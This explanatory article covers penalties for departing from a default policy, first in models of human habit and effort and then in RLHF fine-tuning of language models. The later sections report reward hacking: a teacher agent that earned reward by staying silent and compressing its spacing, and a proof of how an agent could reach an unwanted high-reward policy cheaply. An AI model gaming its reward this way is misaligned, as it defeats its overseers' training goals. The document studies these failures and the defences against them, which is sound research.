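In other cases the problem comes from the training data, and adjusting the penalty may not fix it. Chang and colleagues' two control networks normally learn from a shared store of experience. When each network had its own store, some training runs used one network almost exclusively, probably because the other started out worse and got too little practice to catch up. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports a similar failure with language models. The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3 percent of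 the questions in one test set, and three versions of a learned controller reached about that accuracy by choosing it nearly every time. On a set of medical questions, the controller got 39.2 percent right, while choosing the best model for each question would have got about 83 percent right.

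## Habit and effort: models of human control

In the systems so far, a designer chose the default policy and set the cost of deviating from it. Psychologists describe human behaviour in similar terms, but they have to infer both the default and the cost from what people do. On this view, much behaviour is automatic and runs by default because a person has practised it often. Doing anything else takes *cognitive control*, the mental processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal despite distraction or strong competing responses, and using this control feels like effort. *Examining the alignment between subjective effort and objective force production* gives the example of going for a run when the default is to stay on the couch.

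The standard laboratory example of overriding a habit is the Stroop task. A person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the print. People have far more practice reading words than naming colours, so they are slower and make more mistakes than when they read the word. They also try to avoid exerting control. Ritz, Leng and Shenhav (2021), in *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem*, cite experiments in which people gave up money or accepted pain to avoid mentally demanding tasks.

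Two formal models explain the cost of control as a penalty for leaving a default policy, but they give different reasons for the penalty.

### Linear reinforcement learning

The best first turn in a maze depends on the best second turn, which depends on the third, and all of them can change when a reward moves. A brain would take too long to recompute these choices each time. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) addresses this difficulty with a model that adds a KL penalty of strength λ for departing from a default policy π₀, which makes the problem much easier to solve.

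With this penalty, the value of a state is its own reward plus λ times the logarithm of an average over the next states. If z(s) stands for exp(V(s)/λ), the equation becomes

z(s) = exp(r(s)/λ) Σ π₀(s′ | s) z(s′),

where the sum runs over the states s′ that the agent can reach in one step. The usual planning equation takes a maximum over actions, but this one takes an average, so the equations for all states form an ordinary linear system. Its solution is

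z = M P exp(r/λ), with M = [diag(exp(−r_N/λ)) − T]⁻¹.

Here r lists the rewards at the end points, such as food boxes, and r_N lists the rewards or costs at the states along the way. T contains the default policy's probabilities of moving between those intermediate states, and P contains its probabilities of moving from them to each end point. The matrix M, which Piray and Daw call the *default representation*, describes how closely the intermediate states are connected under the default policy. The rewards at the end points do not affect M or P, so a brain could compute M once and keep it.

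#### A maze with two choices

Suppose a left turn at the start of a maze leads to box A and a right turn leads to a junction, from which the animal can reach box B or box C. Moving costs nothing, λ is 1, and the default policy picks each turn half the time. The stored map MP then contains the default policy's chances of ending up in each box:

| From | Box A | Box B | Box C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
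| Start | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Junction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the boxes contain rewards of 4, 2 and 0, z is 0.5e² + 0.5e⁰, or about 4.2, at the junction and e⁴, or about 54.6, at box A. The two turns are equally likely under the default policy, so the animal turns right with probability 4.2/(4.2 + 54.6), or about 7 percent.

Now the reward in box C rises from 0 to 6. The map stays the same, so only the last multiplication has to be repeated. At the junction, z is now 0.5e² + 0.5e⁶, about 205, and the probability of turning right at the start rises to 79 percent. The animal now favors the correct first turn without having walked the new best route.

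An older model, the *successor representation*, also stores a map of future states, but its map records where the animal's own past choices led. In this maze, 88 percent of the animal's past choices at the junction led to box B. The junction is therefore worth 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 6, or about 2.5 points, under that map, so the animal would keep turning left for 4 points until it had learned a new map.

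The price of the shortcut is a bias towards the default policy. With no penalty, the animal would always turn right after the change. If long practice had made the default policy turn right only one time in ten, the bias would be much stronger:

| Default's chance of turning right | Actual chance at λ = 1 | Actual chance at λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 79% | 96% |
| 10% | 29% | 75% |

A smaller λ reduces the bias but requires the brain to handle a wider range of numbers. The largest term in this example, exp(6/λ), is about 400 at λ = 1, about 163,000 at λ = 0.5 and about 10²⁶ at λ = 0.1. Piray and Daw suggest that neurons could not work with a λ close to zero because their firing rates and precision are limited.

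#### How well the shortcut works

Piray and Daw tested the model on a tree of choices seven levels deep, with random costs between 0 and 10 at each state. Its average cost was close to the minimum. In a 10-by-10 maze, it used one stored map to find the shortest path between every pair of squares.

The model also reproduces replanning by animals and people. In a 1949 experiment, rats explored a maze with two food boxes and then received shocks in one of them. On their next run they avoided the path to that box, although they had not walked it since the shock. People often solve a harder version of this problem, similar to the change in box C above. When a barrier blocks a path, the map itself has to change, but the model can add a small correction instead of recalculating everything.

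The model can fail when actions have uncertain results. Suppose one route leads to a gamble, with equal chances of gaining or losing 10 points whatever the person does. The model plans as though the person could choose the good outcome, so it values the gamble far too highly. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make this mistake or take noticeably longer to plan, but they knew of no test of this prediction.

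Some neural evidence supports a stored map of this kind. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, may encode it. In one experiment, walls that forced rats to zigzag changed the cells' firing patterns, but training rats to run the same zigzag in an open space did not. A map based on a fixed default policy should behave this way, since walls change which moves are possible and training changes only which moves the rat makes. A map based on the rat's own choices should change in both cases. However, the model's account of habits requires the default policy to change with practice, which would eventually alter the map too. Piray and Daw reconcile this with the grid-cell result by assuming that the default policy changes slowly.

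### Habits, Stroop errors and Pavlovian cues

To model habits, Piray and Daw let the default policy gradually shift towards the agent's own choices. They trained it for 1,000 runs to reach a goal in one of four connected rooms. When the goal moved within the same room, the trained default policy worked better than one that favoured no action. When the goal moved to a different room, it worked worse, because the agent tended to enter the old room first.

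The Stroop effect follows from a default policy that favours reading. The table uses Piray and Daw's values, a default probability of 0.2 for naming the colour and a reward of 2 points for a correct answer, with λ = 1. It also includes a word-reading task, in which the default probability of the correct answer is 0.8, and a version of both tasks with twice the reward.

| Task | Correct at 2 points | Correct at 4 points | Penalty for always answering correctly |
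| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the word | 97% | 99.5% | 0.22 |
| Naming the colour | 65% | 93% | 1.61 |

The last column shows the model's cost of control. This cost is about seven times as high for reliable colour naming as for reliable reading, because colour naming is further from the default policy. A larger reward makes the extra control worthwhile, and people do make fewer Stroop errors when correct answers earn money.

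The same mechanism can explain why irrelevant cues influence choices. Suppose a rat learns that a light signals one kind of food and, separately, that each of two levers delivers a different food. When the light comes on, the rat presses the lever for the matching food more often, although the light doesn't affect what the levers deliver. Psychologists call this *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*. In the model, training with the light raises the default probability of the matching outcome from one third to one half. If all the outcomes are equally valuable, their values cancel out and the rat follows its default policy. The model therefore predicts that the bias will persist even when the rat is full and all the outcomes are worth nothing, as it did in the experiment that Piray and Daw simulated.

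These results support a deviation cost but reveal little about why it exists. As Piray and Daw point out, the biases come from the penalty alone, and a learner that had the same penalty but did no planning would show them too. Evidence that the penalty exists to make planning easier has to come from the replanning experiments.

### MDL-C: a simple default and a network that corrects it

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, give a different reason for the penalty: a simple default policy helps an agent learn new tasks. Their model, minimum description length control (MDL-C), is named after the statistical principle that the best description of some data minimises the combined length of a general rule and a list of exceptions. In MDL-C, the data are the agent's behaviour, the default policy is the rule, and departures from it are the exceptions.

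Two neural networks of the same size receive the same inputs. One produces the default policy π₀ and the other, the controlling network, produces the policy π that chooses every action. Together they maximise

expected reward − α KL(π ‖ π₀) − β (complexity of the default network).

The controlling network learns from reward and is subject to the KL penalty. The default network learns only by imitating the controlling network, while random noise disturbs its connections. The complexity penalty favours connections that still work when the noise is strong, and such connections can carry little information. The default network therefore keeps only behaviour it can produce with imprecise connection strengths.

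Galashov and colleagues had to hide part of the state from their default policy, or it would have copied the agent completely. MDL-C instead learns which information the default policy should ignore. Suppose an agent at a junction has to turn left in 90 percent of runs and right in the rest, depending on a cue. The best default policy that ignores the cue turns left with probability 0.9. The KL penalty for always turning correctly is then 0.11 on left runs and 2.3 on right runs, an average of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a default policy that chooses at random. Using the cue could reduce the average to zero, but would make the default network more complex. If the penalty for the added complexity is larger than the reduction in the KL penalty, the network learns to ignore the cue.

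#### Removing the controlling network

The navigation simulation used similar proportions. In a grid of four rooms, a cue directed the agent to the top left corner in 90 percent of runs and to the bottom right corner in the rest. After 30,000 runs, the complete agent followed the cue. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the controlling network, so that the default network chose the actions, the agent ignored the cue and always headed for the top left corner.

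They compare removing the simulated agent's controlling network with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for control. In one study of such damage, unsuccessful journeys often ended at familiar places instead of the intended one, and performance improved with frequent reminders of the goal. Reminders would not help the agent, because its default network ignores the goal, so removing the whole controlling network is a cruder change than the damage in that study.

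In the Stroop simulation, 80 percent of the training trials required reading and 20 percent required colour naming. The default network came to use only the word, ignoring both the colour and the instruction about which task to do, so its choices looked like reading even on colour-naming trials. The controlling network followed the instruction, and the KL divergence between the two networks was highest when the task was to name a colour that conflicted with the word. The complete agent also took longest to reach a clear decision on those trials, as people do.

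When the agent could choose between versions of the task with 90 percent and 10 percent conflicting trials, it preferred the one with 10 percent, as people do. Fewer conflicts mean a smaller KL penalty, so the model produces this preference without a separate term for avoiding effort.

The order in which the agent learned two tasks also mattered. In a 1988 experiment, people learned to call certain shapes by colour names. At first, a shape's actual colour interfered with naming the shape. After long practice, people named the shape faster than the colour, and the shape mainly interfered with naming the colour. MDL-C reproduced this reversal, which fits the idea that practice determines which response is automatic.

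#### Practice that makes behaviour inflexible

In another simulation, the agent earned rewards by pressing a lever until the rewards for pressing stopped. The longer it had trained with rewards, the longer it kept pressing afterwards, as animals do after extended training. At first, only the controlling network favours pressing, and it can change quickly. With more practice, the default network also learns to press, and the KL penalty then discourages stopping. Removing the default network weakened the effect of longer training. Similarly, inactivating the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain area linked to habits, makes trained behaviour in rats easier to change.

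Most of these comparisons concern the direction of an effect, not its size. The model can also produce more than one pattern. In a task where one choice led, with some uncertainty, to one of two states with different chances of reward, some settings produced a controlling network that planned ahead and a default network that mostly repeated rewarded choices, while most settings produced a mixture of the two styles. Moskovitz and colleagues consider this a strength because people often show a mixture, but a model that can produce either pattern is harder to test with such data.

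### Why a simple default helps with new tasks

Moskovitz and colleagues trained the agent to reach goals on alternating squares of the four-room grid, like the black squares of a chessboard, and then gave it goals on the other squares. It found a shortest path to a new goal after fewer attempts than an agent with the same two networks but no complexity penalty. In another test, a simulated walker needed less training to learn to run if it had already learned to stand and walk.

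A default policy can speed up learning because the controlling network starts near behaviour that has worked before. While rewards are still rare, most of the network's guidance comes from the KL penalty. Fox and colleagues derived that a default policy shared by several tasks should be, in each state, the average of the policies for those tasks, weighted by how often each task leads to that state. The average strongly favours going through a doorway that nearly every route uses, but it gives similar probabilities to each direction in the middle of a room, where different goals require different directions.

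After only a few tasks, an unrestricted default network may also learn details specific to those tasks, such as the exact location of old goals, and then steer the agent away from new goals. The complexity penalty removes many of these details. The penalty also helped in a version of the Stroop task. Moskovitz and colleagues trained agents to read words without colours and to name colours without words, then showed them words and colours together for the first time. When the two conflicted, MDL-C named the colour more accurately than an agent with only a controlling network.

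A default policy that helps on average can still do harm in particular cases, as the lever experiment shows. Moskovitz and colleagues reply that such experiments are set up so that past experience misleads, whereas most new situations resemble old ones.

### Rival explanations

#### The expected value of control

The best-known theory of mental effort treats control as a resource that people invest when it is likely to pay. *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* uses a simple version. A person chooses an amount of effort f to maximise

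V_c P(f) + V_e [1 − P(f)] − ηf,

where P(f) is the chance of a correct response with that effort, V_c and V_e are the values of correct and wrong responses, and η is the cost of each unit of effort. The theory explains why people try harder for larger rewards and, as *Cognitive control* notes, why they may not try at all if they doubt that effort will help.

A deviation cost makes the same two predictions, since reward and the chance of success both affect the value of departing from the default policy. The accounts differ when a person's default is to exert a lot of control. Relaxing should then be hard if the cost depends on distance from the default policy, but still easy if it depends on the amount of control. Ritz and colleagues describe a Stroop experiment in which people learned that some features of the display signalled a higher reward for naming the colour and others a higher reward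 for reading the word. When two features that had each signalled colour naming appeared together, reading became the better choice, but people were slow to switch to it. This fits a deviation cost, although Ritz and colleagues caution that people may have prepared for effort out of habit.

They give another reason for a deviation cost. A person can often improve performance in several equivalent ways, for example by focusing on the colour or by suppressing the word. The cost of deviating from a default makes the choice manageable by selecting one of these ways.

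Some findings favour the expected value of control. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* reports that rats gave up reward early in training, when quick random responses would have earned more, and so learned the task faster. An extension of the theory predicts this by adding a value for learning, which neither linear reinforcement learning nor MDL-C includes.

The theory assigns the calculation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the middle of the brain's frontal lobes, but brain recordings have not settled whether this is correct. *Understanding cingulotomy's therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* mentions a patient with damage to the anterior cingulate who could not tell which Stroop trials were harder. According to one experiment, however, activity there reflects learning better than it reflects control. *Misspecified models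 create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes the evidence for the type of control that the experiment assumed.

Piray and Daw, like Moskovitz and colleagues, treat the KL penalty as a specific proposal for the theory's cost term.

#### Arbitration by uncertainty

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a second rival model in 2005, in which two systems compete. One plans ahead, the other relies on which actions have been rewarded in the past, and the one with the more certain estimates takes control. The model also explains why long training makes behaviour inflexible, since the memory-based system's estimates become more certain with practice.

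In MDL-C, the controlling network always chooses the action, and the default network can influence it only through the penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues cite signs of conflict in the brain when people resist a tempting but wrong answer, which suggests that the default response remains active even when it is overridden. Piray and Daw argue that an all-or-nothing choice between systems cannot easily explain partial biases such as Stroop errors, although a model that mixes the two can.

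*Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (Kahn and Daw, 2025) reports a test with 100 people. In each round of an online game, players looked for treasure by choosing one of two islands and then one of two boats on that island. Between rounds, a random boat visited the player, which revealed something about that boat's chances of having treasure without involving an island. A full planner would judge an island by its better boat, while a player with a map of past choices would judge it by the boat they usually picked there.

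People did some of both. The chances of treasure changed 21 times. After 15 of these changes, the better boat on each island stayed the same, so past choices were still a good guide. After the other six, past choices were misleading. The estimated reliance on past choices was 60 percent after the first kind of change and 34 percent after the second.

Kahn and Daw fitted linear reinforcement learning to the same data and found that λ was about 3.7 times as large when past choices were a good guide. This is evidence against a penalty of fixed strength. However, the experiment cannot show whether people mix two strategies or adjust one penalty, because both descriptions predict nearly the same behaviour in this game. Piray and Daw had already suggested that λ should depend on how reliable the default policy has been, which brings their account close to arbitration by uncertainty, but their model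 does not specify how the brain would set λ.

#### Habits from repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argued in 2019 that habits need no reward, because doing something in a certain situation is enough to strengthen the tendency to do it there again. This explains why people and animals repeat earlier choices whatever the outcome. Moskovitz and colleagues also cite recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, that support this account. In part of the striatum, dopamine release seems to signal how unexpected an action was rather than how unexpected a reward was.

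Moskovitz and colleagues accept much of this account. Their default network also learns by imitation rather than from reward. In a simulated gambling task, MDL-C repeated its earlier choices, as rats do, but a version without the default network did not. Piray and Daw likewise train their default policy on the agent's own choices. Repetition can therefore explain how a default policy forms, and the deviation cost explains how that policy competes with reward.

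One testable difference is that a habit built from repetition depends on the actions a person actually takes, whereas the default network in MDL-C learns the probabilities of choosing each action. If someone chooses between two options at random and happens to pick the first one eight times out of ten, repetition should create a preference for it, but MDL-C's default policy should still give the two options nearly equal probability.

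#### Switching tasks and resisting temptation

People respond more slowly just after switching tasks, and the delay shrinks if they have time to prepare. A penalty that depends only on the distance from a long-practised default policy does not predict this delay, because the distance is the same whichever task came before. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that MDL-C does not capture these delays, which other models explain through the detailed workings of short-term memory.

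Temptation may call for a different kind of deviation cost. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) bases the cost on how much value an automatic system loses, rather than on how unusual the action is. Suppose the automatic system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while a deliberate system values them at −1 and 1. Choosing kale gains the deliberate system 2 points but loses the automatic system 1 point. If the penalty for each point the automatic system loses is ψ, the person chooses kale when ψ is below 2.

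Both systems discount a snack meant for tomorrow, but the automatic system discounts it more steeply. With discount factors of 0.6 for the automatic system and 0.9 for the deliberate one, the limit on ψ rises to 2 × 0.9/0.6, or 3. A person with ψ = 2.5 eats the donut today but will commit to kale for tomorrow. A KL penalty does not produce this reversal unless the default policy itself differs between the two decisions. Resisting a delicious food that someone has never eaten before should take effort if the cost depends on temptation, but not if it depends only on practice.

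## Fine-tuning language models with a penalty for leaving the starting model

Unlike a psychologist, a developer who fine-tunes a language model knows the default policy and the deviation cost exactly. The default policy is the model before reinforcement learning, and the deviation cost is a KL penalty. There is usually no meta-controller to choose between the starting model and the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model generates every token, and the starting model is only a reference during training, so only the penalty can keep the fine-tuned model close to it.

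### The standard objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then learns to write responses that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

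where x is the prompt, y the response, r the learned reward, π the model in training, π_ref the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to each token. If the model now gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gave it 0.05, that token adds β log 10, or about 2.3β, to the penalty.

The penalty here is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model, which is most reliable on text like its training data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured this in *Correlated Proxies* by using a small reward model for training and treating a larger one as the true reward. The starting model had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

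The penalty also makes the starting model's faults harder to remove. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets as updating a prior belief. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful response 1 percent of the time, and that response scores 5 points less than any other. At β = 1, its probability falls to about 1 in 15,000, but not to zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that with any KL penalty, once a model is near the optimum, making bad outputs rarer still lowers its total return (reward minus the penalty).

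### Why a good imitator can be a poor safeguard

The starting model learned mostly by predicting text that people wrote. A developer may trust those people to avoid certain behaviour, but the penalty measures distance from the model's predictions of what they would write. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty is therefore unreliable for a capable agent.

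Keeping an agent close to a model that imitates people well doesn't guarantee that the agent stays close to the people. Suppose people never do X in some situation, but the predictive model gives X a probability of 1 in 1,000. The model still predicts people very well, with a divergence of only 0.001 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). An agent that always does X has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the model, but an infinite divergence from the people.

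A careful predictor has to make this kind of error in unfamiliar situations, because it has too little evidence to rule X out. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave, and choose a simple event that has never happened before.
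2. Construct a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. The two hypotheses fit all past data equally well, so no amount of past data can favour the first over the second.
4. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. The predictor as a whole therefore gives the reward-seeking policy at least that share of its probability.
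5. When the event occurs, an agent can adopt that policy at a total cost of at most Δ log 2, or 0.69Δ nats.

For example, if Δ were 20 bits, the share would be about one in a million and the penalty would be at most 13.9 nats. Δ covers the descriptions of the event and the reward, a number needed to search for a good policy, and a small constant. Δ can be small because "maximise the sum of rewards" is a short instruction, even if the resulting behaviour is elaborate. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues show that this occurs extraordinarily slowly.

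The agent may also be penalized only once for a lasting change in behavior. Suppose the first few words of a new pattern have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the starting model. Once those words are in the text, the starting model may predict that the pattern will continue, so continuing it adds almost no penalty. The total divergence is about 6.9 nats whether the pattern lasts for 100 tokens or 10,000, but the average per token falls from 0.069 to 0.00069. At β = 0.1, the total penalty is 0.69 points of reward. The KL penalty then works like a one-time penalty for switching, however long the new pattern lasts, which is why Cohen and colleagues recommend monitoring the total divergence instead of the average per token.

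The theorem shows that a high-reward policy with a small penalty exists, but not that training will find it. The conclusion that such a policy would be harmful depends on the further assumption that near-maximal reward requires something the designers don't want, such as the agent taking control of its own reward.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. A separate model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1. The agent's reward was the sum of these ratings over a 256-token transcript.

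A penalty with a fixed weight was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a hard limit into the agent, a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the rating model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these ratings. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added very little. With 10 nats, the agent made only part of this change. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents left turns empty about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat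 agents did so more often.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the starting model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 85 percent of pairs and better than the 20-nat agents' in 89 percent. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the starting model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 human conversations, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's predictions of it.

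The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that its starting model doesn't rule out, while diverging little from that model. It does not test whether near-optimal strategies are generally simple, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. It is also small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it earned too little reward.

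### A default that asks for help

The proposed remedy keeps the KL penalty but replaces the default policy with a *pessimistic* imitator. This imitator retains every hypothesis that is still reasonably plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

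For example, suppose two equally plausible hypotheses remain:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Ordinary average | Pessimistic imitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.3 |

If hypothesis 2 is true, people never choose C. An agent that always chooses C has a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats, from the ordinary average, but an infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator. As long as the imitator's set of hypotheses includes the true one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. So if an agent's KL divergence from the imitator is within a given limit, its divergence from people is within that limit too. The designer can make the true hypothesis as likely as desired to stay in the set, but a larger set leads to more requests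 for help.

Requests for help become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the group might miss a relevant hypothesis. The remedy would also keep a very capable agent from using good strategies that no person would try.

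### Penalising where the agent ends up

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the starting policy as the reference but change how the penalty measures distance. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, their proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had nearly the same action probabilities as the starting policy, but it left the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise differences in *occupancy*, which is how often a policy visits each combination of state and action.

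Their theory assumes that the proxy reward has a correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions the starting policy visits. If the new policy visits only combinations that the starting policy also visits, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the ratio of the new policy's visiting frequency to the starting policy's, averaged under the new policy, minus 1. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.125 at a divergence of 2.25. At a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a guarantee in general.

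The table shows the true reward with the best penalty weight for each method. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

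The glucose result is the clearest. The KL penalty on actions prevented disaster but did not improve on the starting policy, while the occupancy penalty closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward (−43.4). However, the researchers chose the best penalty weights using the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that a designer who needs such a penalty cannot do this.

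For a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, because the whole response counts as a single action. They differ once a model holds long conversations or uses tools. The choice between KL and χ² matters in both cases. If a 1-in-1,000 response becomes certain, the penalty is 6.9 under KL and 31.6 under the square root of χ², which Laidlaw and colleagues penalise. For a one-in-a-million response, the penalties are 13.8 and 1,000. In their RLHF test, the true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

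A χ² penalty penalizes rare commitments much more heavily than KL does, but it still relies on the predictive model's probabilities, so it can't separate rare behaviour that people would actually show from rare behaviour they wouldn't. Some other measures are worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, only the actions with the highest reward become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself.

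Occupancy is also difficult to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second network that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that this network was undertrained, so the agent still visited situations that the starting policy never did. More training reduced the problem. Their own method optimises performance under the worst true reward compatible with the correlation, which leads to a penalty weight of √(1 − r²)/r on a standardised proxy, instead of √(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.9 the two weights are similar, 0.48 and 0.44, but at 0.4 they are 2.29 and 0.92. The new method did better on worst-case reward, as expected, since it optimises for this, and was competitive on the actual true reward.

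### Penalties that vary by token

A uniform penalty weights every token equally, although only a few may need to change. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes a reasoning model as alternating between writing 100 to 500 tokens of content and making a single decision about what to do next. The penalty adds up over tokens, so its total weight is about a hundred times greater on the content than on the decisions.

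Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, vary the penalty's weight by token. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers in writing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers. Most of its mistakes came at a few "critical tokens", where it had to copy a number with more digits than it was used to and tended to drop a digit. A wrong token there always led to a wrong answer. The starting model was also less certain at these points than elsewhere.

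Their method multiplies each token's penalty by the starting model's certainty, raised to a power. Certainty is 1 when the model gives one token all the probability and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. With a power of 10, a token with a certainty of 0.99 keeps 90 percent of its penalty, while one at 0.5 keeps 0.1 percent. This partly restores the role of a meta-controller, since a rule now determines where the model may depart from its default. In a test with a model trained on up to seven digits and fine-tuned on eight, the weighted penalty led to significantly higher accuracy than the standard one. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its original level.

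Vassoyan and colleagues' rule loosens the penalty in unfamiliar situations where the starting model is uncertain, while Cohen and colleagues want to tighten it in those situations. Loosening it helps in arithmetic because the reward is reliable and the starting model's habits are the problem. If the reward is flawed, a looser penalty makes it easier to exploit. Vassoyan and colleagues tested only one small model on one task, and their rule does not help where the starting model is confidently wrong.

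### What developers do now

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty for deviating from a predictive model. Recent training reports describe more varied practices, especially for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and the reward is harder to exploit.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open model, removes the KL penalty from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to speed up improvement. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, because a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, drops the penalty because the two graphics processors used for training did not have enough memory to hold both the model in training and the starting model.

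Removing the penalty seems to have little effect on accuracy in such tasks. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 41.5 percent on five sets of mathematics problems before training, 53.4 percent after training with the penalty, and 54.0 percent after training without it. These scores do not measure whether the model lost other abilities or picked up unwanted behaviour, which the penalty is mainly meant to prevent.

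Training without this penalty still limits how the model changes. GLM-5's method, for example, restricts how much each update can learn from tokens whose probability has already shifted. Such limits slow the model's drift but do not bound the total, as with the hotel cooling system that updated its own default every night. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a newer version of the model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a penalty for leaving the version that had just generated the training data was essential for stability. Without it, a standard algorithm's errors increased during training when rewards were rare. The models in that test started from scratch, so the penalty was not there to preserve a trusted starting model.

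The penalty's poor reputation may come partly from how developers estimate it. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a common method that systematically pushes the model in the wrong direction did worse than every unbiased method tested. DeepSeek's developers corrected a similar error. Their old formula made training unstable because it reacted far too strongly when a token had become much less likely than under the starting model.

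Developers of specialised models often keep the standard penalty where a good result is harder to define. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assessing scientific papers, gives the penalty a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalysts, uses the penalty to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs".

Large developers also use KL divergence after reinforcement learning, to combine or recover skills. GLM-5's last training stage pulls the model towards its own earlier versions, because training on one goal after another had eroded earlier abilities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with a weighted sum of KL divergences from more than ten specialist models. Each specialist was trained with reinforcement learning, so the final model moves towards policies shaped by reward.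 If a specialist has learned to exploit a flaw in its reward, this stage would teach the final model to do the same.
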